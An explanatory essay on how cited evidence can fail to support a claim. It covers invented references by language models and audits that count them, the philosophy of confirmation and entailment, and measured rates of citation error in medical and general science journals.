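# When cited evidence does not support the claim, in science and in AI reasoning

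## What a citation promises and how it can fail

A citation links a claim to a source that the writer offers as support for it. A claim is a sentence, or part of one, that can be true or false. The source is a document, and the passage is the part of it that should support the claim. Scientists, lawyers and encyclopaedia editors have long used citations so that readers can check what they have not seen for themselves, and AI systems that answer questions now attach them to their answers. Even when the source is real and quoted accurately, a citation may give the reader no reason to believe the claim.

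Suppose a review article says that "drug X lowers deaths among people over 75" and cites a clinical trial. In that trial, researchers gave drug X to adults aged 40 to 60, and the patients' blood pressure fell. The researchers did not count deaths. The trial is real and did test drug X, but it does not support the claim. Six separate questions about the citation help to identify exactly what went wrong.

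1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it on topic, i.e. about the same subject as the claim?
3. Does the passage entail the claim, or at least support it?
4. Is the source itself right?
5. Did the writer leave out evidence to the contrary?
6. Did the writer use the source at all in reaching the claim?

Small changes to the example show how a citation can fail on existence, topic or support. If the reference lists authors, a journal and a page range, but no journal ever printed such a trial, the citation fails on existence and the other questions hardly arise. If it instead points to a real trial of an asthma inhaler in children, it passes on existence and fails on topic. The blood-pressure trial passes both and fails on support. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is, and supports it, by a looser standard, if it makes the claim more probable. The trial falls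 well short of entailment because the researchers measured a different outcome in different people. A sympathetic reader could try to close the gap by assuming that high blood pressure kills and that a drug which works at age 50 also works at 80. Those may be reasonable guesses, but the reader is supplying them. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026), which proposes a way to classify how a source can back an AI-written statement, treats support that depends on further assumptions as a possible category of its own, beside quotation, paraphrase, deduction and induction.

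Anyone who is skimming can easily mistake an on-topic source for one that supports the claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) has annotators give each cited snippet two separate scores from 1 to 5, one for how well it supports the claim and one for relevance, meaning how well it helps with the user's question. If a user asked what drug X does to the body, the blood-pressure trial would score high on relevance but get a 1 or at best a 2 on support. A 2 means that the annotator can see why the snippet was chosen but isn't certain that it backs the claim.

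Suppose instead that the trial did study patients over 75, and that the published paper reports fewer deaths among those who took the drug. The passage entails that the drug lowered deaths in that trial, and it strongly supports the general claim. But if the researchers left every patient who died in the first month out of their count, the paper is wrong, even though the reviewer has represented it faithfully. A citation can also mislead when the trial is sound. Suppose four larger trials in the same age group found no difference in deaths, and the reviewer knew of them but cited none. This is selective citation, and a reader could not detect it by inspecting only the cited trial.

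The last failure concerns reliance, meaning whether the writer based the claim on the cited source. Suppose the trial is sound, it supports the claim, and there is no contrary evidence, but the reviewer took the claim from a sales brochure, wrote the sentence, and then searched for a paper to cite. The citation is post-rationalised, because the writer attached it to a claim reached without it. A reader who only wants to know whether drug X saves lives can reasonably ignore this, since the trial is still just as good. But it matters a great deal to a reader deciding whether to trust the reviewer's next sentence, because this way of working will produce false sentences whenever the brochure is false and the reviewer finds a passable paper to cite.

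A citation can pass a later question and still fail an earlier one. The reviewer in the original example may have misread the blood-pressure trial and sincerely relied on it, in which case the citation passes on reliance but fails on support. The presence of a citation settles none of the six questions, because a citation is only the writer's assertion that support exists. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through AI systems, bases its definitions on the difference between asserting a link and having someone else judge that the link holds. It counts a citation error when the writer asserts support but the judge finds none, and an attribution gap when support exists but the writer did not point to it.

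### How a language model comes to cite

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers, but it still writes by predicting a piece of text, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. On its own, the model produces a reference the same way. It generates author names, a title and a journal that fit the preceding text, without looking anything up.

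Most systems that people now use for research add retrieval. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns documents. The system then puts passages from these documents, usually numbered, into the text that the model works from, and the model writes its answer with the numbers after its sentences. If every number leads back to a returned document, we can be fairly sure that the cited sources exist. But they may not support the answer, because the model can still draw on what it learned in training, and no step forces a sentence to agree with the passage it cites. For the same reason, the model may not have relied on the passages it cites. *Citation Failure* (2025), an analysis of how models go wrong when they cite, suggests that a model may rely less on the documents it is given if its training data already contained the answer, and says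 that nobody had studied how this affects citation.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. Asked about drug X, a model might write that a trial showed a fall in blood pressure, that high blood pressure is a common cause of death in old age, and that the drug therefore probably saves lives. The text may contain no numbered references, but the model gives these facts as reasons for its conclusion, as an article does with cited passages. Most of the six questions therefore apply to them too.

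Citations appeal to people who oversee AI systems because, if checking is much easier than doing the work, people could verify work they could not have produced. Suppose a model reads three hundred papers overnight and returns a forty-page assessment of drug X. The doctor who commissioned it cannot redo the work and may lack the statistics to follow parts of it, but can compare each sentence with the passage cited for it. If that is too slow by hand, the doctor can use a checker, a model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. Software splits the report into claims and pairs each one with its cited passage, and the checker classifies each pair. Some checkers output yes or no. *SemanticCite* (2025) describes one that sorts claims into four classes ranging from supported to unsupported, including one for cases it cannot decide. The share of claims that pass then becomes an oversight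 signal, a measurement that people use to decide whether to trust, correct or retrain the system.

If the checker is good, a verdict of this kind shows whether the source supports the claim. It does not show whether the source is right, what the writer omitted, or whether the writer used the source. It also does not show that the source exists, unless someone fetched the document first.

### References to documents that do not exist

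Invented references have had more public attention than all the other failures combined, and researchers are now trying to count them. One of the largest studies, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from a ten percent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

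In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested only whether a work with the cited title exists. They set aside the 18.2% of references that had no title and searched for each remaining title in an index that combined two large bibliographic databases. A candidate counted as a match if the two titles differed by at most three single-character edits, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of the combined length. This matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed items that were not academic works, such as news articles, and re-extracted titles that the software had garbled. A second search left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for these in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if the work itself turned up or if at least three records mentioned the title. They required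 three because an invented reference can enter Google Scholar through the paper that contains it.

What remained was still a mixture of inventions, typing errors and obscure but real works. Zhao and colleagues did not try to sort it item by item. They reasoned that unmatched references from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, could not be inventions of such models, and took the rate at that date as ordinary error. In simplified form, their regression is

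U = α + ε(t) + γ(venue) + noise,

where U is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one, γ absorbs lasting differences between the venues in which the cited works appeared, and ε(t) is the rise in the unmatched rate in month t over November 2022. The number of invented references in a month is then ε(t) times the number of references in that month. In August 2025 the excess stood at 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Their data stopped there, so they fitted an exponential curve and projected the rest of the year. The total for 2025 came to 146,932.

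The figure of 146,932 is therefore a partly projected estimate of the excess, not a count of identified fakes. Zhao and colleagues call it conservative, with some reason, since their matching rules are lenient and a title-only test misses every reference that pairs a real title with the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found one such reference, with a real title and venue but every author wrong. The title test could also err in the other direction, since a real work would count as non-existent if the reference distorted its title badly enough. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe a distorted reference that a dental journal printed and later corrected. It referred to a real preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, but gave a similar title, the wrong journal and an identifier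 that did not lead to the preprint.

The number of fabricated references is much less certain than the trend. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit with one by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers over a little more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Topaz and colleagues counted individual fabrications, while Zhao and colleagues inferred an excess. This difference probably explains much of the gap, and anyone who quotes either number ought to say which method produced it. Both teams found a steep rise. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one of every 458 in 2025, and one of every 277 in early 2026.

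The models have meanwhile improved. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that recent models given the same prompts rarely invent references, though some still do. This improvement may take a while to show in print, since papers that appeared in early 2026 were mostly written in 2025 or earlier, and not every author uses the newest model.

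This is nonetheless the easiest of the six failures to catch. A search of public indexes usually shows whether a work exists, and the person or program searching doesn't need to understand the paper. Naddaf and Quill describe an AI-generated reference on brief psychotherapy whose first author works on that subject, whose co-authors have published with the first author, and whose volume and page numbers are plausible for the year. One search is still enough to expose it. Checks can be wrong or inconclusive, however. When *Nature*'s reporters examined by hand the 100 publications that a screening tool had ranked most suspicious, out of more than 4,000, they confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, found that the suspect references in 22 were genuine, and could not decide about 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

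Invented references get into print mainly because hardly anyone has been checking for them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation on arXiv, where moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints survive into the journal version. Publishers can fix this by checking references with software, and several have begun to. Looking up the reference to the blood-pressure trial in an index would not reveal a problem, because every detail of the reference is correct. Zhao and colleagues say that citing real works for claims they do not make is both more common than inventing references and harder to detect.

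## Entailment, evidential support and relevance

Checking whether a real reference supports a claim requires comparing the cited passage with the claim, and the result depends on which relation between them the checker looks for. Logicians, engineers who build language software and philosophers of science have each defined such relations, and a passage can meet one definition but not another. The blood-pressure trial does not entail, in any sense of the word, that drug X lowers deaths among people over 75. But a doctor who reads the trial may reasonably think the claim slightly more likely than before, which counts as support under a definition common in the philosophy of science.

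### Logical and textual entailment

In logic, a passage entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible world in which the passage is true. "Three dogs are on the sidewalk" entails "more than one dog is on the sidewalk", but the second sentence does not entail the first. A passage that entails a claim still entails it when combined with any further fact.

Ordinary prose rarely meets this standard. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point out in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019) that the logical definition assumes words keep the same meaning in every context, and this makes it hard to apply to real text. Language engineers therefore use a looser notion, textual entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set it out in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the record of a contest in which programs had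 to decide whether one short text followed from another. Under their definition, the second text follows from the first if people would typically infer it, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. Later contests used a slightly sharper wording, repeated as the standard one in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), by which one text entails another if a typical reader of the first would conclude that the second is "most likely true".

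The words "most likely" allow a pair to count as entailment without certainty. One text in the 2005 collection describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and its hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Dagan and his co-authors count this as entailment, though they concede that he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994. Under their guidelines, the text must cover every part of the hypothesis, but a very probable inference is enough. They also told annotators to avoid pairs where the inference had some probability but not clearly a very high one. The collection should therefore contain few of the borderline cases that people meet when checking real citations.

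*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to text written by AI. A claim s is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a passage P with it and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". In the paper's example, an encyclopaedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. According to that paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the hearer has to work out his age from the dates.

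The test needs a claim that a reader can interpret on its own once the date of speaking is fixed. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify because the reader can't tell who "he" is, so the evaluator must recover the full meaning from the preceding conversation before comparing it with the passage. Some cases are still awkward. Suppose a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must also know that those three films make up the trilogy, and Rashkin and colleagues note that such knowledge varies from person to person.

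Other researchers have classified the ways a citation can fail to support a claim. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, distinguish contradictory references from "extrapolatory" ones, which lack the information needed to settle whether the claim is true. In their extrapolatory example, an AI answer says the highest price of petrol is $6.34 a gallon, in California, but the cited news item gives only a national average and says the price exceeds $5 in ten states. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, add a category for partial support. In their example, the claim is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the cited passage lists Ledger in the cast without naming his role.

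Hu and colleagues call their fourth class "irrelevant", which can be confusing. They apply the word to any passage from which one could infer nothing about the answer. In their example, the answer is about the twins who played two of the Weasley brothers in the Harry Potter films, and the cited passage is about an actor who played a different brother, so it is classed as irrelevant even though it is plainly on topic. Philosophers use another sense, in which a passage is relevant to a claim if learning it changes the claim's probability. The Ledger passage is relevant in that sense, because someone who learns that he was in the film has more reason to think he played Patrick.

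### Raising a probability and making it high

Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence arrives, and P(H | E) for its probability given evidence E. On the probabilistic account,

E supports H if P(H | E) > P(H).

If P(H | E) equals P(H), E is irrelevant to H, and if P(H | E) is lower than P(H), E counts against H. Logical entailment is the limiting case in which P(H | E) equals 1.

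The philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw that this differs from another thing people mean by support. Fitelson, in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, quotes his distinction between "firmness", how probable H is on the basis of E, and "increase in firmness", how much E adds to the probability that H had already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the gap with a positive test for a rare disease. Suppose that 1% of people have the disease, and that a positive result is ten times likelier in someone who has it than in someone who doesn't. The rule for updating is

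odds after = odds before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H),

which gives 1/99 × 10 = 10/99, or a probability of 10/109, about 9%. In a town of 10,000, the test might flag 90 of the 100 people who are ill and 891 of the 9,900 who are well, so that 90 of the 981 positive results are correct.

The positive result has made disease nine times as probable, but the patient is still 91% likely to be healthy. For disease to be more likely than not, the result would have to be over 99 times as likely in ill people as in healthy people. For disease to be 95% likely, the ratio would have to be 1,881. Confusing an increase in probability with a high final probability leads to absurd conclusions. If support meant a final probability above 90%, a positive test would support the hypothesis that the patient is healthy, even though it lowered the probability of that hypothesis from 99% to 91%.

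For this reason some theorists have given up firmness as an account of evidence, while others keep it. *Evidence and counterexample to positive relevance* discusses the view of the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who requires a high final probability and denies that raising the probability is either necessary or sufficient. On his view, with a threshold of one half, the positive test would be no evidence of disease. That is hard to accept, since the result would lead a doctor to order a second test. But Achinstein's condition fits what many readers expect of a citation, which is that it entitles them to believe the sentence it is attached to. Textual entailment is similar, since it requires a sentence to be "most likely true".

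People who agree that support means raising a probability still disagree about how to measure it. For example, a piece of evidence that is three times as likely if H is true as if H is false raises the probability of H from 50% to 75%. Measured by the difference in probability, this evidence gives more support than the medical test, 25 percentage points against 8. Measured by the likelihood ratio (the factor by which the odds grow), the medical test gives more, 10 against 3. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes these and other measures, each with its advocates. Anyone who designs a five-point scale for support therefore has to choose a measure or leave annotators to choose one without noticing.

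The account provides a simple practical test, because if E supports H, then the falsity of E must count against H. The encyclopaedia describes a forensic psychiatrist who takes a child's report of abuse as confirming a father's guilt, and would have taken the child's denial as confirming it too. At most one of these can raise the probability of guilt. Similarly, a reviewer who would have cited the trial of drug X for the same sentence whatever its result has not treated the result as evidence.

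### Support does not pass down to consequences

If a passage entails a claim, it also entails everything that follows from the claim. Firmness behaves similarly, since a consequence is always at least as probable as the claim it follows from. Raising a probability is different, because evidence can make a claim more probable without making all of its consequences more probable. The philosopher Carl Hempel, however, required any theory of confirmation to count evidence for a hypothesis as evidence for its consequences.

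Evidence can raise the probability of a claim without raising the probability of something the claim entails. *When Confirmation Transmits*, by Yablo and Fitelson, gives an example in which someone draws a card at random from a pack and we learn only that it is black. This doubles the probability that the card is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26. Being the ace of spades entails being an ace, but the probability of an ace stays at 1/13 (4/52 before and 2/26 after), because learning that the card is black doubles the probability of each black ace and rules out both red ones.

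Evidence that supports a claim can even count against something the claim entails. In *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, Earman and Salmon (1992) retell Carnap's example of a chess tournament with ten equally matched players.

| | Locals | Out-of-towners |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Suppose ten players, five of them women, are equally likely to win. Learning that a woman won raises the probability that an out-of-towner won from 1/2 to 3/5. That hypothesis entails that an out-of-towner or a senior won, but the probability of this consequence falls from 7/10 to 3/5, because two of the three players who would make it false are women. Yablo and Fitelson construct a case in which the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis by 49 percentage points and lowers that of its consequence by the same amount.

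They also prove that if H1 entails H2, the gain in H2's probability equals the gain in H1's minus the gain in that of "if H2, then H1". Evidence for H1 therefore supports H2 if and only if H1 gains more than this conditional does. In the card example, the probability of "if it is an ace, it is the ace of spades" rises from 49/52 to 50/52. This equals the 1/52 gained by "it is the ace of spades", so "it is an ace" gains nothing. Matthew Kotzen gives a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. The evidence supports H2 whenever it makes H1 more probable than H2 was at the start.

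Editors often try to make a claim safer by replacing it with a vaguer one that follows from it. If the cited passage entails the original claim, it also entails the vaguer one, but if it only supports the original, it may not support the vaguer one at all. Evidence that supports each of two claims may fail to support their conjunction. Learning that a card is red doubles the probability that it is a heart and the probability that it is a diamond, but it cannot be both. Support can also be lost along a chain of sources. Fitelson uses the black card to argue against the slogan that "evidence of evidence is evidence". Suppose John has seen the card. Learning that it is black makes it more likely that he has decisive evidence for an ace, namely that it is the ace of spades. But it does not make an ace any more likely.

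### Black crows, total evidence and defeaters

One might at least expect a positive instance to favour a general claim, as a black crow seems to favour "all crows are black". The statistician I. J. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, described a situation in which it does the reverse. We know that we live in one of two worlds. The first contains 100 black crows, no crows of any other colour and a million other birds. The second contains 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random from our world, and it is a black crow. The probabilities of this are

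in the first world, 100 / 1,000,100 ≈ 0.00010;

in the second world, 1,000 / 1,001,001 ≈ 0.00100.

The likelihood ratio is 9.99 in favour of the second world, where not all crows are black. A person who thought the two worlds equally likely before the draw should now give "all crows are black" a probability of about 9%. Good's analysis combines two steps. Learning that the bird is a crow favours the second world by a factor of ten, since crows are ten times as common there. Learning that this crow is black favours the first world, but only by a factor of 1.001. The intuition that a black crow must support the claim comes from considering only the second step.

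Hempel (1967), in *The White Shoe*, replied that Good's example does not refute his principle, because the principle concerned the sentence "c is a crow and c is black" taken by itself, whereas Good had added information about two worlds and a method of sampling. This is a fair defence of the principle, but readers of a citation always bring background knowledge. Good's example shows that the same true, accurately quoted sentence can support a claim given some background knowledge and undermine it given other background knowledge.

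Fitelson draws a related contrast between entailment and support. Someone who learns that a card is the ace of spades can conclude that it is a spade, however the card was chosen. Someone who learns that a card is a ten or a jack has evidence that it is a face card, since the probability rises from 3/13 to 1/2, but only if the card was drawn at random from a standard deck. If the dealer had removed the jacks, the same information would rule out a face card. A judge can assess entailment from the two texts and common knowledge, but must also know how the evidence came about to assess support.

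Carnap answered the problem of background with the requirement of total evidence. If the probability of H on E is 3/4, a person is justified in believing H to that degree only if they know E "and nothing else" of relevance. A doctor who has read one favourable trial of drug X and four larger ones that found no effect should therefore base their belief on all five. The favourable trial still supports the claim that X works, because the claim is more probable given all five trials than given the other four alone.

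The requirement causes its own problems when applied too literally. Fitelson doubts that anyone can make good sense of knowing E and nothing else. Another difficulty is the problem of old evidence. Once a person knows E, its probability is 1, so by the formula it can no longer raise the probability of anything. Yet astronomers had known of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it in 1915 with general relativity, and nearly everyone regards the anomaly as strong evidence for the theory. A common fix is to ask how probable H would have been for someone who knew everything else but not E. Readers need to do the same if they want to know what a cited passage contributes to a claim they have already heard argued.

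Evidence can also stop supporting a claim without any new evidence against the claim. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, information that takes away a reason for belief. A rebutting defeater, such as the four larger trials, is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if a wall looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the wall removes that reason, but it is not evidence that the wall is any other colour. Under the lamp, the wall would look red whatever its colour, so the likelihood ratio drops to 1.

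Suppose a doctor learns that the researchers in the favourable trial left out every patient who died in the first month. This undercuts the report, because fewer recorded deaths might be about as likely whether or not the drug works. A search for contrary evidence on drug X will probably find rebutting evidence, which concerns the same question as the claim. But it could easily miss an undercutting fact, which may appear in a retraction notice or in an audit of the hospital's records that never mentions the drug.

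### The case for and against entailment as the standard

Most systems for checking citations test for some version of entailment. The main argument that this is too strict goes back to David Hume, who observed that almost any body of evidence is logically compatible with many rival hypotheses. For example, no number of trials in which drug X lowered deaths entails that it lowers deaths in general. The problem is greater in theoretical science. Astronomers used spots on telescopic images as crucial evidence for Newton's law of gravitation, but as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes, a description of the spots and a statement of the law may share no vocabulary, so neither can entail the other.

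Textual entailment avoids part of this problem by accepting very probable inferences, but it still handles modest evidence badly. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, and three independent findings are each ten times more likely if it is true than if it is false. One finding raises the probability to 9%, two raise it to 50%, and all three raise it to 91%. A checker that judges each passage separately by whether it makes the claim probable will reject all three, although together they do make it probable.

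Defenders of entailment can reply that the writer should narrow the claim. "In one trial of patients over 75, fewer of those taking drug X died" follows from the trial report, and it tells readers what the researchers found so they can decide how far to generalise. Much bad citation would disappear if writers narrowed their claims this way. But the reader, or the writer a paragraph later, still has to get from the narrow claim to the general one, and no entailment check covers that step.

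The opposite complaint is that entailment is too weak, because a single passage can entail a claim that the whole body of evidence refutes. While making test data for checkers, Yue and colleagues took a correct answer, that Paul was the apostle with a thorn in his side, and changed "Paul" to "John" in the reference. The right label for the answer is then "contradictory", although the answer is true. By the same standard, the false claim that the apostle was John would count as supported. Entailment guarantees only that the claim is at least as probable as the passage, which is a weak guarantee when the passage is probably false.

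Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They don't judge whether statements are true, and they assume that the source is a suitable reference, leaving its quality to separate measures. Entailment is therefore a good test of whether a source makes a claim, but a poor test of whether to believe it. The two complaints are compatible because they concern different uses of the test. It is too strict when someone uses it to reject good inductive evidence, and too weak when someone believes a claim only because it passed.

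### When readers disagree about entailment

All of this assumes that people can tell whether a passage entails a claim. Researchers in language technology usually ask several people and take the majority answer or the average, which assumes that there is one right answer and that individual labels scatter around it. To test this assumption, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 pairs of short sentences from each of five existing collections and had 50 crowd workers rate each pair on a slider, from "definitely not true" through a neutral middle to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

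If raters disagree about a pair only because of noise, their ratings should form a single hump around the true answer, wide for hard pairs and narrow for easy ones. If they read the pair in different ways, the ratings may form two or more humps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one restricted to a single bell curve and one free to use several. They then compared how well each model predicted the held-back ratings. The two did about equally well for most pairs. Where they differed, the model with several humps nearly always predicted better, so the extra humps were not an accident of the ratings used to fit it. The disagreement also persisted when they collected more ratings and varied the amount of context.

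For pairs like these, the average rating may not match any rater's opinion. If half the raters put the slider at 40 and the other half at 0, the mean is 20, a level of confidence that no rater reported. Adding more raters would measure this split more precisely but wouldn't resolve it.

How far this applies to citations is less certain. The sentences had at most 20 words, the raters were untrained, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions light to get natural judgements. They recount an old dispute over this approach. Annie Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 that the definition of textual entailment should specify how much world knowledge a reader may use and separate what a sentence entails from what it suggests. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should be natural for untrained people, since the aim is to model the inferences they actually make. The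 field has mostly followed Manning. Zaenen's side has the better case for checking citations, because a reader needs to know which assumptions a verdict of "supported" rests on. Rashkin and colleagues, who trained their annotators and gave them detailed guidelines, report moderate to high agreement.

Many raters can share the same misreading, so a second peak in the ratings does not prove that the raters behind it had a good reason. To separate mistakes from real ambiguity, an evaluator could ask annotators to explain each label and have others judge whether the explanations are sound. If two labels for the same pair both have sound explanations, the pair is ambiguous.

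The *Lord of the Rings* example shows how such a split can arise without carelessness. One annotator accepts the claim because they treat the list of films in the trilogy as common knowledge, while another does not because the passage doesn't state it. A majority vote then records which convention more annotators followed. If an automated checker's output differs from the resulting gold label, the checker may only have followed the other convention.

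## Citation errors in science and how they spread

Since at least 1985, researchers have checked by hand whether published references support the statements that cite them. That year, De Lacey and colleagues checked 300 references in medical journals and judged 15% to be wrong. Dozens of similar studies followed, most of them in medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 of them, covering 32,074 quotations. In this literature, a quotation is any use of a reference to back a statement, whether or not it repeats the source's words. A quotation error is a reference that does not back the statement. Misspelt names and wrong page numbers do not count.

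Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1 to 20.0%. They estimate that 8.0% of all quotations contain major errors, meaning the source does not support the statement at all. A reader should therefore expect about eight errors in an article with 50 citations, four of them major. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so language models caused almost none of these errors.

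### How raters classify errors

Researchers still use De Lacey and colleagues' examples of citation errors. One author made a major error by writing that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and citing sources that did not mention the syndrome. Another made a minor error by referring to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

*Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives further examples. One author cited an article by Lowe as evidence that drinking alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but Lowe wrote about treatment and did not discuss causes. Other authors wrote that their human subjects' blood lead levels were below those usually associated with poor kidney function, but the study they cited found that rats poisoned with lead when young still had poor kidney function after their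 blood lead had fallen to normal. Mogull classes both errors as major and a third as minor. In the third, the writers stated that serum retinol (vitamin A) had no association with cancer, but cited a study that had looked only at breast cancer.

In the retinol case, the cited source does not entail the claim, much as evidence from patients aged 50 does not entail a claim about patients aged 80 in the drug X example. "Minor" errors therefore include some failures of support that could mislead a reader, as well as slips that would mislead nobody. Many researchers also count secondary quotations as errors. A secondary quotation cites a source, such as a review article, for a result that the source took from somewhere else. Baethge and Jergas put the rate of these at 5.3%, based on the 18 studies that reported them.

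Seven of the 46 studies stated how well their raters agreed, using a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The average kappa was 0.73, which researchers conventionally call good. Suppose two raters each mark 17 of 100 quotations as wrong. By chance they would agree on about 72 of the 100 (0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72). With a kappa of 0.73, they agree on about 92. They both mark the same 13 or so quotations as wrong, and each marks about 4 more that the other accepts.

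Raters agree much less about minor errors. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), found only one study that reported agreement separately for major and minor errors, and in that study the kappa for minor errors was 0.26. If two raters with that kappa each found 8 minor errors in 100 quotations, they would have only two or three in common, so the rate of major errors is safer to rely on.

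### Why the estimates differ

The confidence interval of 14 to 20% expresses uncertainty about the average over many studies. The result of a single new study could be expected to fall anywhere between 5 and 46%, the 95% prediction interval. Mogull illustrates some of this spread with two studies of orthopaedic journals, done within about two years of each other by similar methods, which found error rates of 34.2% and 17.9%. Yet in the two journals that both studies sampled, the rates were close: 22.8% and 20.0% in one, 15.8% and 16.2% in the other. The choice of journals probably explains most of the gap, so the average of 16.9% is a poor guide to any particular journal or specialty.

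The estimates also depend on what researchers divide by. In 2015 Jergas and Baethge estimated a total error rate of 25.4%, and many people have since repeated that a quarter of medical citations are wrong. But most of the underlying studies divided the number of wrong citations by the number of works cited, although authors often cite the same work more than once. Suppose an article lists 100 works and cites them 156 times, and 25 of those citations are wrong. The error rate is 25% if you divide by works but 16% if you divide by citations. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 studies behind the 2015 figure, using an estimated 1.56 citations per work, they got 17.0%. Mogull had made the same correction to 15 studies, which found 804 errors across 3,337 cited works, or 24.1%. Those works were cited an estimated 5,535 times, so the error rate was 14.5%.

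This correction may go too far. Some of the original researchers recorded at most one error per reference, however often the article cited it, so dividing by all the quotations treats that reference's other quotations as correct. The error rate averages 12.7% in the 22 studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, compared with 21.5% in the other 24. They take this as a sign that their overall figure is conservative, and the true average could well be closer to a fifth than a sixth.

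Baethge and Jergas report no improvement in the error rate over forty years. Their estimated trend is almost exactly flat, but the interval around it is wide enough that the odds of an error could have fallen by about two thirds or doubled over that period. "No detectable improvement" is therefore a safer reading than "constant". They also found only slightly fewer errors in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal. In an earlier study of wrong quotations, Baethge judged only 5% to be negligible for the message of the citing paper.

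### Beyond medicine

Citation errors are no less common in other sciences. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found errors in 25%, with a sampling uncertainty of about ±5 percentage points. According to Times Higher Education, they drew the citations evenly from five journals, including *Science* and *Nature*.

In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) showed each of 2,648 authors a paragraph from a real article that cited one of their papers. 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, and this rate did not differ significantly between disciplines. When asked whether their paper supported the statement, 62.4% said it did so fully, 29.5% said partially, 6.5% said it was unrelated, and 1.6% said it contradicted the statement. The last two groups total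 8.1%, almost the same as the rate of major errors that Baethge and Jergas calculated from outside raters' judgements.

The match may be partly coincidence. Only about 2% of invited authors took part, which Wakeling and colleagues blame mainly on spam filters. Four fifths of the participants were in the health or life sciences. Authors know their own findings best, but they can be touchy about how others describe them. Some called a citation inappropriate because a different paper would have been a better choice, which has little to do with whether the cited paper supports the claim.

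However, authors also cite for reasons other than evidence, such as crediting whoever had an idea first, naming the origin of a method, or directing readers to background. In the survey, 47% of respondents thought the citing authors had used their paper only as background. A critic could object that error studies judge all of these citations by the standard for evidence. This is partly fair, but raters already make allowances. Jergas and Baethge describe sentences of the form "for a long time psychiatrists have debated about X", followed by references. Strictly, such a sentence needs a source that documents a long debate. Baethge and a colleague accepted papers that were merely examples of the debate, and Jergas and Baethge believe most other raters were equally lenient.

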